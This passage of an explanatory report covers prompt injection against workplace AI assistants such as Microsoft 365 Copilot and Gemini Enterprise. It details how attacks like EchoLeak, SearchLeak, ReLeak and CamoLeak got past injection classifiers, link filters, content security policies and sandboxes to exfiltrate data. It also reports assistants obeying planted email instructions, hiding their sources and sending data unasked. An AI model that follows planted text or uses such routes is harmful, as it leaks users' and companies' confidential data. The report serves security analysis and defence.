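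The probes need access to a model's internals, so Ye and colleagues used them only on open models of between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and they ran the 1,000 trials on just one of these. They report that by June 2026 the leading closed models mostly resisted forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust reasoning that sounds wrong but still do not recognize where text comes from.

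Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, later found that models rely on formatting as well as style, in proportions that differ between models. The platform puts special markers at the start and end of each part of the input, and it converts any imitation in an email into ordinary characters. The researchers point out that a model could therefore safely identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the label after it. Even a very small network could do this. But in normal training data, the genuine markers, formatting and style all indicate the same source, so a model can do well in training by relying on any of them.

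Edelman and colleagues then wrote tool results that imitated the style and formatting of a user's message. They compared how often six commercial models carried out a harmful office task when the user asked for it and when the same request came inside a tool result. GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of requests from the user and 47.8% of those in tool results, so the true source made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished the two best, complying with 34.8% from the user and 22.0% in tool results. The test favored the attacker, who could insert any characters, whereas a careful platform would strip out imitation markers. Training a small experimental model against imitated style made it more vulnerable to imitated formatting.

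*When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which the software around the model puts untrusted text back into the input at a higher level of authority. This could happen if a platform summarized Dana's email into memory and then added the memory to the system prompt. The supplier's words would reach the model under the system's label, so even a model that followed labels perfectly would obey them.

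### Why a database can separate commands from data

Prompt injection was named by analogy with SQL injection, the vulnerability in Lilli. Both arise when a program joins its own instructions to someone else's text. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that the comparison misleads developers by suggesting that prompt injection has a similar fix.

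Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input to the database separately. The database parses the command before it fills in any input, so if someone types a command where a customer's name should go, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds none. This protection is complete for every value sent this way, but Lilli's developers applied it only in part.

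A language model predicts the next token from everything in its context, without first fixing the meaning of the instructions and then reading the data. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, and an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The developer's instruction and the applicant's line both affect the prediction, and no rule in the software prevents the applicant's line from doing so. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

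His statement that there is no distinction between data and instructions inside a model is slightly too strong. Edelman and colleagues show that the input contains reliable markers of where text came from. Training could make models depend on these markers more, but it would not guarantee that they always do. Brodt and colleagues also note that the outcome of SQL injection is deterministic, while that of prompt injection is not. A planted email that fails in ten of a developer's tests may therefore still work on the eleventh attempt.

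There is also reason to doubt that better training alone could give the same protection. A database does not have to understand the customer's name, but an assistant has to understand the supplier's email and use it in its answer. If the supplier writes that the parts will be late unless Dana confirms by Friday, a good answer mentions Friday. The assistant must let the email change what it tells Dana but not what it does for her. A database handles these as separate operations, while a model produces both the answer and any request to use a tool through the same process.

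### Borrowed authority

If the model follows the supplier's instruction, the possible damage depends on whose permissions the assistant is using.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of this problem, tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also saved statistics about its own use, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing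 records.

Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer who ran it and another from Tymshare, and it could not specify which one it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them.

Hardy explains why making the compiler check the file name would not fix the problem. Customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, so the compiler could not refuse all such requests. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and someone would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Some customers might also have a legitimate right to write to the compiler's directory. The file name did not show who had the authority to write to the file.

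His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to use the billing file would have no capability for that file, so the trick would be impossible.

At Dana's firm, the assistant is the deputy. Dana asks when the parts will arrive, and the assistant searches with her permissions. One of the emails it retrieves contains the supplier's instruction to look up what the customer is paying and include the figure in a message. The supplier cannot open the customer database, but the assistant requests the record with Dana's permissions, so the platform allows it. The supplier has used Dana's access even though every check gave the correct result.

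The assistant is harder to secure than Hardy's compiler in one respect. Different pieces of code produced the compiler's two kinds of output, so a programmer could have told each piece which authority to use. The model produces one tool request, which does not show whether it came from Dana's question or the supplier's email. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He repeats a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. The rule would have stopped the supplier, but it would also have stopped Dana from getting her answer if answering requires both the supplier's email and the customer's order.

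Aim Labs introduced a narrower term, "LLM scope violation", for what happens to the data. According to Ravia, this occurs when an attacker's instructions in untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Instructions in the supplier's email, which comes from outside, should not be able to make the model use a customer record that the email's author could not read.

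Confused deputies and scope violations overlap but are not the same. If the supplier's email makes the assistant send the account manager a misleading message in Dana's name, the assistant is a confused deputy, but there is no scope violation unless it also draws on data that the supplier could not read. If the email makes the assistant include the customer's prices in its answer to Dana, that is a scope violation even though Dana is allowed to see them. The supplier still learns nothing unless the prices also get out of the company.

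### Hard cases

The definitions seem clear when the author is a malicious outsider, but they are harder to apply to the text an office assistant reads every day.

Suppose the supplier honestly asks Dana to send the current drawings. If she asks the assistant what is new in her mail, it should report the request. If she tells it to deal with the supplier's requests, she has authorized it to send the drawings, though presumably not the customer's price list. If she asks only about the delivery date and the assistant sends the drawings, it has acted without authority, even though the supplier meant no harm and the email was not an attack. An assistant that acts on honest requests from outsiders without the user's approval will probably act on dishonest ones too.

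Suppose the firm has a policy, stored in SharePoint, that staff must describe every delivery date as an estimate. Dana did not write the policy, and it reaches the model through retrieval, but the assistant should still follow it. A rule to ignore all instructions in retrieved text would therefore be too strict. Even perfect recognition of role labels would not solve the problem, because the policy and the supplier's email can both arrive as tool results, and the model must treat them differently.

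Whether retrieved text should direct the assistant depends on who controls the text and whether the company meant it to govern the assistant. *When Binaries Talk Back* (2026), which is about AI systems that analyze suspicious programs, distinguishes the tool that created a record from whoever controls the record's contents. It also treats whether those contents may direct an action and which claims they can support as separate questions. Microsoft's search may fetch a page accurately, but if 200 employees can edit the page, any of them can write a "policy" there. The company could put the rule in the system prompt, or reserve one folder for binding policies and let only a few people edit it. Without such an arrangement, the model can rely only on how official the text sounds, which an attacker can imitate.

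Whether a malicious employee is committing indirect injection depends on who is using the assistant when it reads the instruction. A salesperson who asks the assistant for colleagues' pay is its user, so an ordinary permission check can block the request. If the salesperson instead hides an instruction in a shared spreadsheet and a colleague in HR asks the assistant about it, the attack is indirect injection, because the person who wrote the instruction is not the assistant's user. It may also be a scope violation, since the HR colleague's assistant can reach pay records that the salesperson cannot.

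This case shows that text from inside the company is not necessarily trustworthy. Ravia explains scope violation with an email from outside the organization and data from inside it, which fits EchoLeak well. For the HR records, though, instructions in a sales spreadsheet deserve no more trust than instructions in the supplier's email. The important comparison is between what the text's author may read and what the assistant can reach for its current user. Kim and colleagues' labels for attackers can also confuse people here, because their "internal adversary" has access to the assistant's own components, such as its memory or its model, and most malicious employees do not.

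A user can also deliver the attack by accident. Greshake and colleagues describe people who copy text containing hidden instructions from a website and paste it into a chatbot. If Dana pastes part of the supplier's email into her question, the platform will label all of it as hers, even though she did not write the email and does not intend the assistant to obey it. This still meets the definition of indirect injection, despite the label.

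### Why wording cannot settle the matter

The same sentence can be authorized in one place and unauthorized in another. "Send the latest price list to this address" is a proper instruction if Dana types it, but not if it appears in an email she wants summarized. A test that examines only the sentence gives the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with file names. Deciding correctly also requires knowing who wrote the text, what the user asked for, and what the author is entitled to.

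Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this observation in *Readable Before Actionable*. They placed the same command, such as a simple sum, in a message that told the model to carry it out and in a message that told the model to summarize it. They varied the quotation marks and other formatting separately, so that formatting did not indicate which instruction the message contained. In two small open models, a classifier could tell the two situations apart from the model's internal numbers. On the hardest version of the test, it scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

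This complicates the account by Ye and colleagues, because it shows that a model can represent the difference between an instruction and a piece of data. However, the two experiments tested different things, since Yu and colleagues stated the task openly in the user's message and no attacker was trying to disguise the command. They also found that a model can have this information without using it. In one model, editing the internal signal at later layers changed which tool the model chose in 82 to 98% of cases. The same kind of edit never changed the choice at earlier layers, even though the classifier could already read the signal there.

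Wording still provides some evidence. A filter can reasonably block a supplier's email that addresses an AI system and tells it to conceal something. But an attacker can avoid such wording. Ravia's team wrote its email as instructions to the recipient and never mentioned an assistant, and Microsoft's filter let it through. An honest colleague might have sent Dana many of the same sentences.

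## How company data gets out: the conditions and the documented attacks

The supplier's email may get Dana's assistant to look up what the customer is paying. To steal that information, an attacker also needs an exit channel, which is any route that can carry data the assistant has read to an outsider.

The best-known rule about when such a theft is possible is Willison's "lethal trifecta". *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a short commentary on Ravia's account of the EchoLeak attack, lists three conditions: the system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it has some way to send data out.

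### The three conditions at Dana's firm

Dana's assistant meets all three conditions. It can read the customer database, it reads the supplier's email, and its answers can include images that her browser loads from the web. Removing any one of these would stop the supplier from getting the price, but each removal has a drawback.

Suppose the firm uses a separate assistant, with no link to the customer database, to answer questions about outside mail, and so removes the private data. The search still retrieves the supplier's email and the model may still follow its instructions, but there is no price to find. The supplier might still get data from the conversation, which is itself private. Ravia lists the chat history and the names of the user and the organization among the things that EchoLeak could leak.

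Suppose instead that the firm removes the untrusted text by excluding outside mail from the search. The model then receives neither the planted instruction nor the delivery date. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, mention reports that Microsoft added such options after the attack, and they concede that Copilot may then miss relevant information. The measure also does not protect against a colleague who hides an instruction in a shared spreadsheet.

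The firm could also remove the assistant's ways of sending data out. The platform would show answers as plain text, load nothing from the web, and give the assistant no means of sending messages. The model might still look up the price and add it to Dana's answer, where she would see an odd figure. The supplier could then get the price only through Dana, who might paste the whole answer into her reply.

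Ori Lahav, a researcher at the data-security company Rubrik, argues that the three things that make an assistant useful also create the risk, and that all three are growing. He made the remark at a briefing in Tokyo in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*.

The rule's three conditions are necessary for a theft but not sufficient, because the model also has to obey the attacker's instructions. The conditions don't all have to be met in a single conversation. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that could save its instructions in the assistant's memory. If the supplier's email saved instructions this way on Monday, they could affect a conversation about prices on Thursday in which nobody mentions the supplier.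 A firm that treated memory as trusted text would see nothing wrong with Thursday's conversation.

### An attack that needs no exit

The supplier's email could contain an instruction to delete the complaints about late deliveries from the customer database. This attack sends no data out of the company and does not require the assistant to read anything confidential, so blocking every way for data to leave would not prevent it. The supplier could also have the assistant change the bank account that the firm pays.

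Willison's rule is about theft, so it does not cover this case. A firm that used it as its only test would approve an assistant that reads outside mail and edits records, as long as the assistant could not send anything.

Bargury (2024), in slides on Microsoft Copilot for the Black Hat security conference, gives a wider list. An attacker needs a way in, instructions that take control of the model, and either a way out or "a way to cause impact". Combining this with Willison's conditions gives a better test. Let U mean that the assistant reads untrusted text, P that it can read private data, E that it has an exit, and W that it can make a harmful change. The assistant is exposed if

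U and ((P and E) or W)

Removing P or E still leaves W, so sabotage remains possible. Only removing U blocks both theft and sabotage, but for an office assistant it is probably the most disruptive of the four to remove, because so much work arrives from outside. W has also become more important. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send email on its own at the time of EchoLeak. Microsoft and Google now sell agents that send messages and change files.

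A harmful change made by an assistant can also expose data. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack by the security company Miggo that hid instructions for Google's Gemini in the description of a calendar invitation. When the victim later asked an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini summarized the private ones, wrote the summary into a new calendar event, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' settings, the attacker could read the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw. Because the attack made no request to an outside website, a firm checking how data could leak has to include every place where the assistant can write and an outsider can read.

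### How EchoLeak passed four defences

EchoLeak sent data out in a web address. When a browser requests an address, the server can log all of it, including any text after the server's name. If the model writes a link with the customer's price in the address and someone follows the link, the price appears in the server owner's log.

Microsoft had foreseen this. Copilot had several defences against it, and Ravia's team at Aim Labs got past them one after another.

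The first was a classifier for injected instructions, which missed the email because the team had addressed it to a human reader.

The next defense removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click them. Models format text in a notation called Markdown, where a link's address usually comes right after its text. In a less common form, the address is elsewhere in the answer and the link's text refers to it. Microsoft's filter recognized only the usual form, so links in the other form stayed in the answer. The team could now get data out, but only if the victim clicked the link.

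To remove the need for a click, the team had Copilot write an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically. The filter had the same gap for images, but a third defence, the Content Security Policy, stopped the attack. A website sends this policy to the browser to list the sites from which the page may load images and other material. Copilot's list consisted mostly of Microsoft's own services and did not include the team's server, so the browser blocked the image.

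Ravia's team got around this by searching the permitted sites for one that would fetch an outside address on request. SharePoint could do this, but only if the victim first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Microsoft Teams could do it without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then requested it from the attacker's server. The policy applies only to requests from the browser, so it did not block the request from Teams.

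The email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image.

Ravia's team studied each of the four defences until they found its gap, and a defence stops very little against an attacker who knows its gap. If each defence independently stopped 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 would get through all four, but that calculation applies to an attacker who tries things at random.

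Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft made initial repairs in April and completed the fix in May, and both companies disclosed the attack publicly on June 11. Customers did not have to install anything. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix.

People disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which someone turned prompt injection into concrete data theft from a product in use. Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks already shown in a dozen products. Ravia's own claim is narrower and more defensible: the targeted user did not have to click anything or point the assistant to a malicious file, and the attacker was not limited to a small category of data. "Real-world" in the subtitle of Reddy and Gujral's study refers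 to a real product, and the attack had no known victims.

### Later attacks on Google's and Microsoft's assistants

Three more disclosures followed the same pattern. In December 2025 Noma Security published GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise. In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, an attack on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In December 2026 Ravia's group, renamed Cato AI Labs after the network-security company Cato bought Aim Security, published three flaws in Copilot under the name ReLeak.

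| Attack | How the text got in | What it could read | How the data left | What the victim did | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Everything in the model's context | Image request, passed on by Teams | Asked an ordinary question | May 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Shared document, email or calendar invitation | Mail, calendar entries and documents within the employee's reach | Image request to the attacker's server | Ran an ordinary search | By November 2025 |
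| SearchLeak | Link to a genuine Microsoft site | Mail, calendar and files open to the victim | Image request, passed on by Bing | Clicked the link | By June 4, 2026 |
| ReLeak: image | Email | Whatever the victim's permissions allowed | Image request, passed on by Bing | Made an ordinary request | November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak: file | Email | Same | Address in a generated file, which a Microsoft service opened | Same | November 11, 2026 |
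| ReLeak: code | Email | Same | Program run by Copilot | Same | September 17, 2026 |

All of these except SearchLeak are zero-click attacks, which need no action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the assistant.

SearchLeak also differs in how the attacker's instructions reached Copilot. Taler (2026) explains in *SearchLeak* that a link to Copilot's search page can contain the search terms, and that Copilot treated those terms as instructions. The attacker therefore did not have to plant a document or hope that a search would retrieve it. The instructions arrived as if the victim had typed them, so a defence against instructions in retrieved text would not have applied. Software that checks for suspicious links would probably have let this one through because it led to a real Microsoft site. Taler had already used the same trick in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot,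 and was surprised that it worked on the company version, which has additional safeguards.

The ReLeak emails got past Microsoft's injection classifier much as EchoLeak's had. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same request when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Copilot sent the data without asking the victim first.

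#### From the context to everything the victim can search

EchoLeak took data that was already in the model's context, so what the attacker could get depended largely on the victim's question. If Dana asked about a delivery, the attacker could get a few emails, a page of the contract and a customer record.

In the later attacks, the planted instructions made the assistant run searches. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that a GeminiJack attacker could have Gemini collect documents containing words such as "confidential", "salary" or "API key". At Dana's firm, the attacker could reach any of the 40,000 documents she is allowed to open, instead of a handful of passages. The employee would still get a normal answer to the question.

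One image request can typically hold no more than a few thousand characters of text, but that is often enough for an attacker. Taler's demonstration took only the title of an email, but companies put login codes in email titles. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such a code often stays valid for several minutes, giving an attacker time to enter another account with it.

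#### A safeguard that acted too late

Taler found that Microsoft's safeguard against images in Copilot's search answers acted too late. It wrapped the answer in a block that the browser displays as plain text, which would have made the image harmless. But Copilot added the block only after the model had finished, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image by then.

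The request went to Bing, which was on the browser's list of permitted sites. Bing's search-by-image function fetches any image address it receives, so in SearchLeak it contacted the attacker's server, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

#### When Google heard about GeminiJack, and what it changed

Published accounts give different dates for Noma's report to Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* states that Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it the same day, and that Google confirmed receipt in August. SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* also gives June, but SecurityWeek gives May and attributes the date to Noma. June seems more likely because two of the three accounts give it. SC Media dates the completed fix to November, so the flaw stayed open for about five or six months.

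Google's fix is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, which had shared its retrieval system. Noma wrote that the fix dealt with the underlying confusion between instructions and content, but its research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma did not know what Google had changed. Noma's claim needs more support, because that confusion is a deep-rooted problem in current models and Google may have only blocked the route by which data left.

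#### Why SearchLeak has two severity scores

Microsoft rated SearchLeak's severity 6.5 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Both scores use the standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) formula and differ in one input.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's official record of the flaw, states that the attack requires an action by the user. The tracking site cvefeed.io has a page with the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), whose change log includes an analysis from June 8 that marks user action as not required. All the other inputs are identical. For a flaw of this kind, version 3.1 of the formula adds a number for impact to a number for ease of attack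 and rounds up to one decimal place:

Action required: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5

No action required: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Microsoft's input is correct because the victim had to click a link. The change log contradicts The Next Web's claim that the US database also shows 6.5. Microsoft separately rated the flaw "Critical" on its own scale.

The Next Web gives EchoLeak's score as 9.3, higher than SearchLeak's, although SearchLeak could search more widely once the victim had clicked. The difference is a poor guide to the danger to a company, because neither score reflects how many employees would click a link to a genuine Microsoft page or how much data a particular employee can open.

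### Why closing one exit left others open

An attacker using EchoLeak had to get past every defence along a single route, but when a product has several exits, a gap in any one of them is enough. If each exit had an independent 10% chance of containing a gap, a product with four exits would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of at least one gap, and a product with twelve would have a 72% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show why adding exits can make it easier to steal data from an assistant even while its maker fixes every reported flaw.

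Copilot has gained more ways to leak data as it has added features. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the three that Cato used for ReLeak, each of which worked on its own.

The image flaw resembled the older attacks. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both identify Bing as the service that passed the data on, while TechRadar mentions Teams. Bing is more likely. If it was Bing, the case is awkward for Microsoft, because its record of June 4 describes SearchLeak as fully mitigated, yet Bing was again forwarding data from Copilot's answers when Cato reported the flaws it had found, between July 29 and August 20.

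The second flaw involved Copilot's ability to create files. Copilot put the stolen data into a web address inside a document and saved the document to the company's storage. A Microsoft service that processes new files in the background then opened the address. Cato reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The browser's list of permitted sites did not apply because no browser was involved. Punto Informatico notes that the request could go out even after the chat had ended.

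The third used Copilot's ability to write and run programs, which it does in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no outside connection. According to TechRadar, the sandbox's settings directed programs to send their traffic through an intermediary. The restriction worked only if programs followed those settings. Cato had Copilot remove them, and the program then connected directly to the internet. Microsoft gave this flaw a score of 8.6.

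Rubrik's ChatMate attack began when a victim uploaded an ordinary-looking document that contained hidden instructions. Copilot's sandbox could not reach the internet, but the machine it ran on could, and a flaw in Microsoft's cloud software let the attackers' code break out onto that machine. The attackers could then question the victim's Copilot from their own screen, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the document. Microsoft had repaired a different flaw in the same sandbox months before ChatMate. HeadTopics reports that Rubrik notified Microsoft in February 2026, and that Microsoft finished the repair in April and paid a $48,000 reward.

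Another gap in Amazon's sandbox for AI agents let programs look up website names even with network access switched off, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). The lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so a program can send the owner data by putting it in the name, without ever connecting to a site. The replies can carry commands back. The security company BeyondTrust reported this in September 2025, and Amazon answered that the sandbox was working as intended. It advised customers who need complete isolation to use a stricter network mode.

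Some defences failed because they blocked one format but missed another with the same effect, as the link filter in the EchoLeak case did. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a Copilot feature that displayed web pages written by the model. Microsoft removed image tags from those pages but not background images loaded through style sheets, which set a page's colours and layout.

#### Leaking data through a fixed list of addresses

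A stricter defence is to let the model use only complete web addresses that already exist, so it has nowhere to insert the price, but researchers have beaten this defence too.

GitHub's coding assistant loads outside images through GitHub's own server, which accepts only addresses with a valid cryptographic signature from GitHub. An attacker cannot forge the signature, so adding data to an address makes it invalid. *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* (Underhill, 2025) explains how the CamoLeak attack got around this. The attacker obtained signed addresses in advance, one for each letter or symbol, each leading to an invisible image on the attacker's server. The planted instructions then made the assistant list those images in the order that spelled out the secret. ZombieAgent used the same idea against ChatGPT, with one ready-made address for each letter and digit and another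 for spaces.

The attacker learns the data from which addresses the victim's browser requests. One choice among N addresses conveys log₂ N bits, so 37 addresses, one for each of the 26 letters, ten digits and a space, convey about 5.2 bits per request. A five-digit price takes five requests. Even two addresses would be enough, but the attack would need more requests because each would convey only one bit. An exact list of permitted addresses therefore helps only if attackers cannot see which ones the browser requests.

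#### What the fixes had in common

Most of the failed defences protected a single component or format. The browser's list covered only the browser, the link filter covered one way of writing links, and SearchLeak's safeguard covered only the finished answer. Data can get out wherever software handles the model's output, or runs its code, and can contact an outside server. Microsoft's teams presumably did not consider Bing's image search or the service that processes new files part of Copilot. Taler recommends that companies review their lists of permitted sites and treat any site that fetches addresses on request as a possible route out. This review would have caught Teams and Bing, but not the file service or the sandboxes.

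The fixes were still worth making. Microsoft and Google run these services themselves, so each fix protected all customers at once, and an attacker who knew only the old route had to find a new one. But customers were exposed for weeks or months before each fix, usually without knowing it. In ReLeak, an email could still take control of the assistant about a year and a half after Aim Labs had published EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made".

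### Have criminals used these attacks?

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here as demonstrations and reported them to the companies concerned. Neither the researchers nor the vendors have reported any victims of the four main attacks. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Microsoft's record for SearchLeak gives "No" under exploitation, and the US cyber agency CISA entered "none", according to *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* on the tracking site exploit-intel.com. Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. Accounts of GeminiJack describe only what an attacker could have done.

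Microsoft's statements are evidence against widespread use of the attack, but the company could easily have missed a few careful thefts. An employee would have had little chance of noticing one, since the answer looked normal and did not list the planted email among its sources. The customer's own network monitoring would have shown a request to Teams or Bing. Microsoft was in a much better position to detect a theft, because its servers passed the data on and it could search their records, but it also has the strongest commercial reason to find nothing.

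Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), which draws on field work by Google's incident-response business, describes attackers as moving from direct chat prompts to complex indirect prompt injection. It warns that one poisoned source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for an intruder. This suggests that the technique has moved beyond research, but the description is too general to confirm that anyone has stolen data from a shared assistant.

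Companies have confirmed leaks of another kind, in which an assistant shows employees something they should not see. Bargury, technology chief of the security firm Zenity, says the firm has seen many such cases, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*. Microsoft has also admitted that Copilot summarized emails labelled confidential from users' Sent and Drafts folders despite policies meant to prevent it. These failures involved real company data but no planted text or outsider.

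The only large confirmed theft through a connected AI product so far is the one from Salesloft Drift's customers, which used stolen tokens. Stolen tokens may be the easier way in, since a planted email works only if the model follows the instructions in it and has a route for sending data out, which the vendor may soon close.

This could change as such routes become easier to find. Cato's researchers discovered ReLeak by having AI agents write malicious prompts and test them against Copilot, and criminals can use the same method.

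## Whose permissions the assistant should act under

In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, Copilot fetched only data its user was allowed to open, which is the limit Microsoft sets for it. People often conclude that an assistant exposes nothing new, since employees could have opened all of this material anyway.

That conclusion needs four further premises:

1. The company's permissions match what it wants each employee to see.
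2. The employee decides what the assistant looks up.
3. Only that employee sees the answer.
4. The platform applies the permissions, and any stricter rules the company has set, without mistakes.

Each of these can fail while Copilot stays within that limit, or very nearly.

### Permissions that were already too broad

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch, posted on TikTok on December 1, 2026, in which an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring plan with "Don't Share" in its name and suggests that she plan for her job ending in February. The sketch exaggerates a kind of leak that Bargury's firm has often seen.

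The usual cause is oversharing, giving employees access to more information than their work requires. Microsoft attributes most of it to configuration rather than malice. Someone leaves a site open to the whole organization, the default sharing link works for everyone, or a file's permissions don't match its folder's. John also cites group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI* reports that, in a 2024 government trial, Copilot let some participants open documents they should not have had permission to see, largely because staff had not classified or stored them properly. Figures on how common this is come mostly from companies that sell remedies. Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025* says that close to 60% of organization-wide records contain sensitive information, and that Copilot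 accessed almost three million sensitive records per organization in just over 3,000 user interactions. That is nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction, far more than one answer could use, so "accessed" probably has a very broad meaning there.

A survey by ShareGate, which sells management tools for Microsoft 365, produced two conflicting results. HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* reports that 93% of IT leaders said Copilot's access reflected appropriate permissions, while 29% of organizations said AI tools had already brought up sensitive internal data that they should not have reached. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22% gave both answers. Many IT departments evidently trust permissions that have already let AI tools reach data they shouldn't.

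Defenders of Copilot blame data exposure on a company's permissions, not on the assistant. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* argues that Copilot reflects a company's security and does not bypass it. An agency representative in the Australian trial made a similar argument. They are right about who has to fix the problem, but the assistant may still make it worse. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* agrees that Copilot gives nobody additional access, yet calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying it, because Copilot makes existing access "far more visible and efficient".

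The disagreement is about whether "exposure" means the files an employee could open or the chance that someone actually reads them. The assistant does not add to the files an employee could open, but it considerably raises the chance that someone reads one, and a company suffers harm only when that happens. Suppose that one of Dana's 40,000 documents is a misfiled list of salaries. Opening them all at ten seconds each would take her 111 hours. Bargury told John that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious people, but agents do not get tired or frustrated.

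This can be overstated, since Dana might have found the list in seconds by typing "salary" into the search box she already had. The assistant matters more when people aren't looking for such a file. If Dana asked about her own pay review, the assistant could bring up the list because its meaning is close to her question, even if she didn't know it existed. Microsoft points out in its guidance that an intruder who takes over an account gets the same help.

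Companies can narrow the permissions, but they have to keep doing it because staff keep creating files and sharing links. Narrowing them also removes access that some people rely on. A quicker measure is Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft setting that hides chosen sites from Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* cites a survey by CoreView, another seller of Microsoft 365 tools, in which two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data.

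### Instructions from others, and answers that reach others

Dana does not decide everything the assistant looks up. When the supplier's email turns the assistant into a confused deputy, the permission check confirms that Dana may read the customer's price record but does not check whether she asked for it.

Perhaps few companies keep external email away from the model. The Copilot setting for this is off by default and was still in preview in August 2026, according to Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*.

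People other than Dana may also read the answer. She might ask the assistant to draft a reply to a colleague, improve a document that ten people share, or post an update in a Teams channel. The platform checks her permissions but not theirs, so they may see information from documents that only she can access. People made the same mistake before assistants existed, by pasting from the wrong file. But Dana can tell which file she is pasting from, while a paragraph the assistant drafts may combine five sources she has never opened.

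### Confidential mail that Copilot summarized anyway

In early 2026 Copilot processed content that companies' data loss prevention policies barred it from using. Such a policy can prohibit Copilot from processing anything with a given sensitivity label. It is stricter than an access-control list because it applies even to messages the employee is allowed to read.

Copilot Chat was picking up items in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in a service advisory quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders did not appear to be affected. Customers first reported the fault on January 21, Microsoft's advisory is dated February 3, and by February 10 Microsoft was rolling out a fix. The fault lasted at least 20 days for some customers, and nobody outside Microsoft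 knows when it began.

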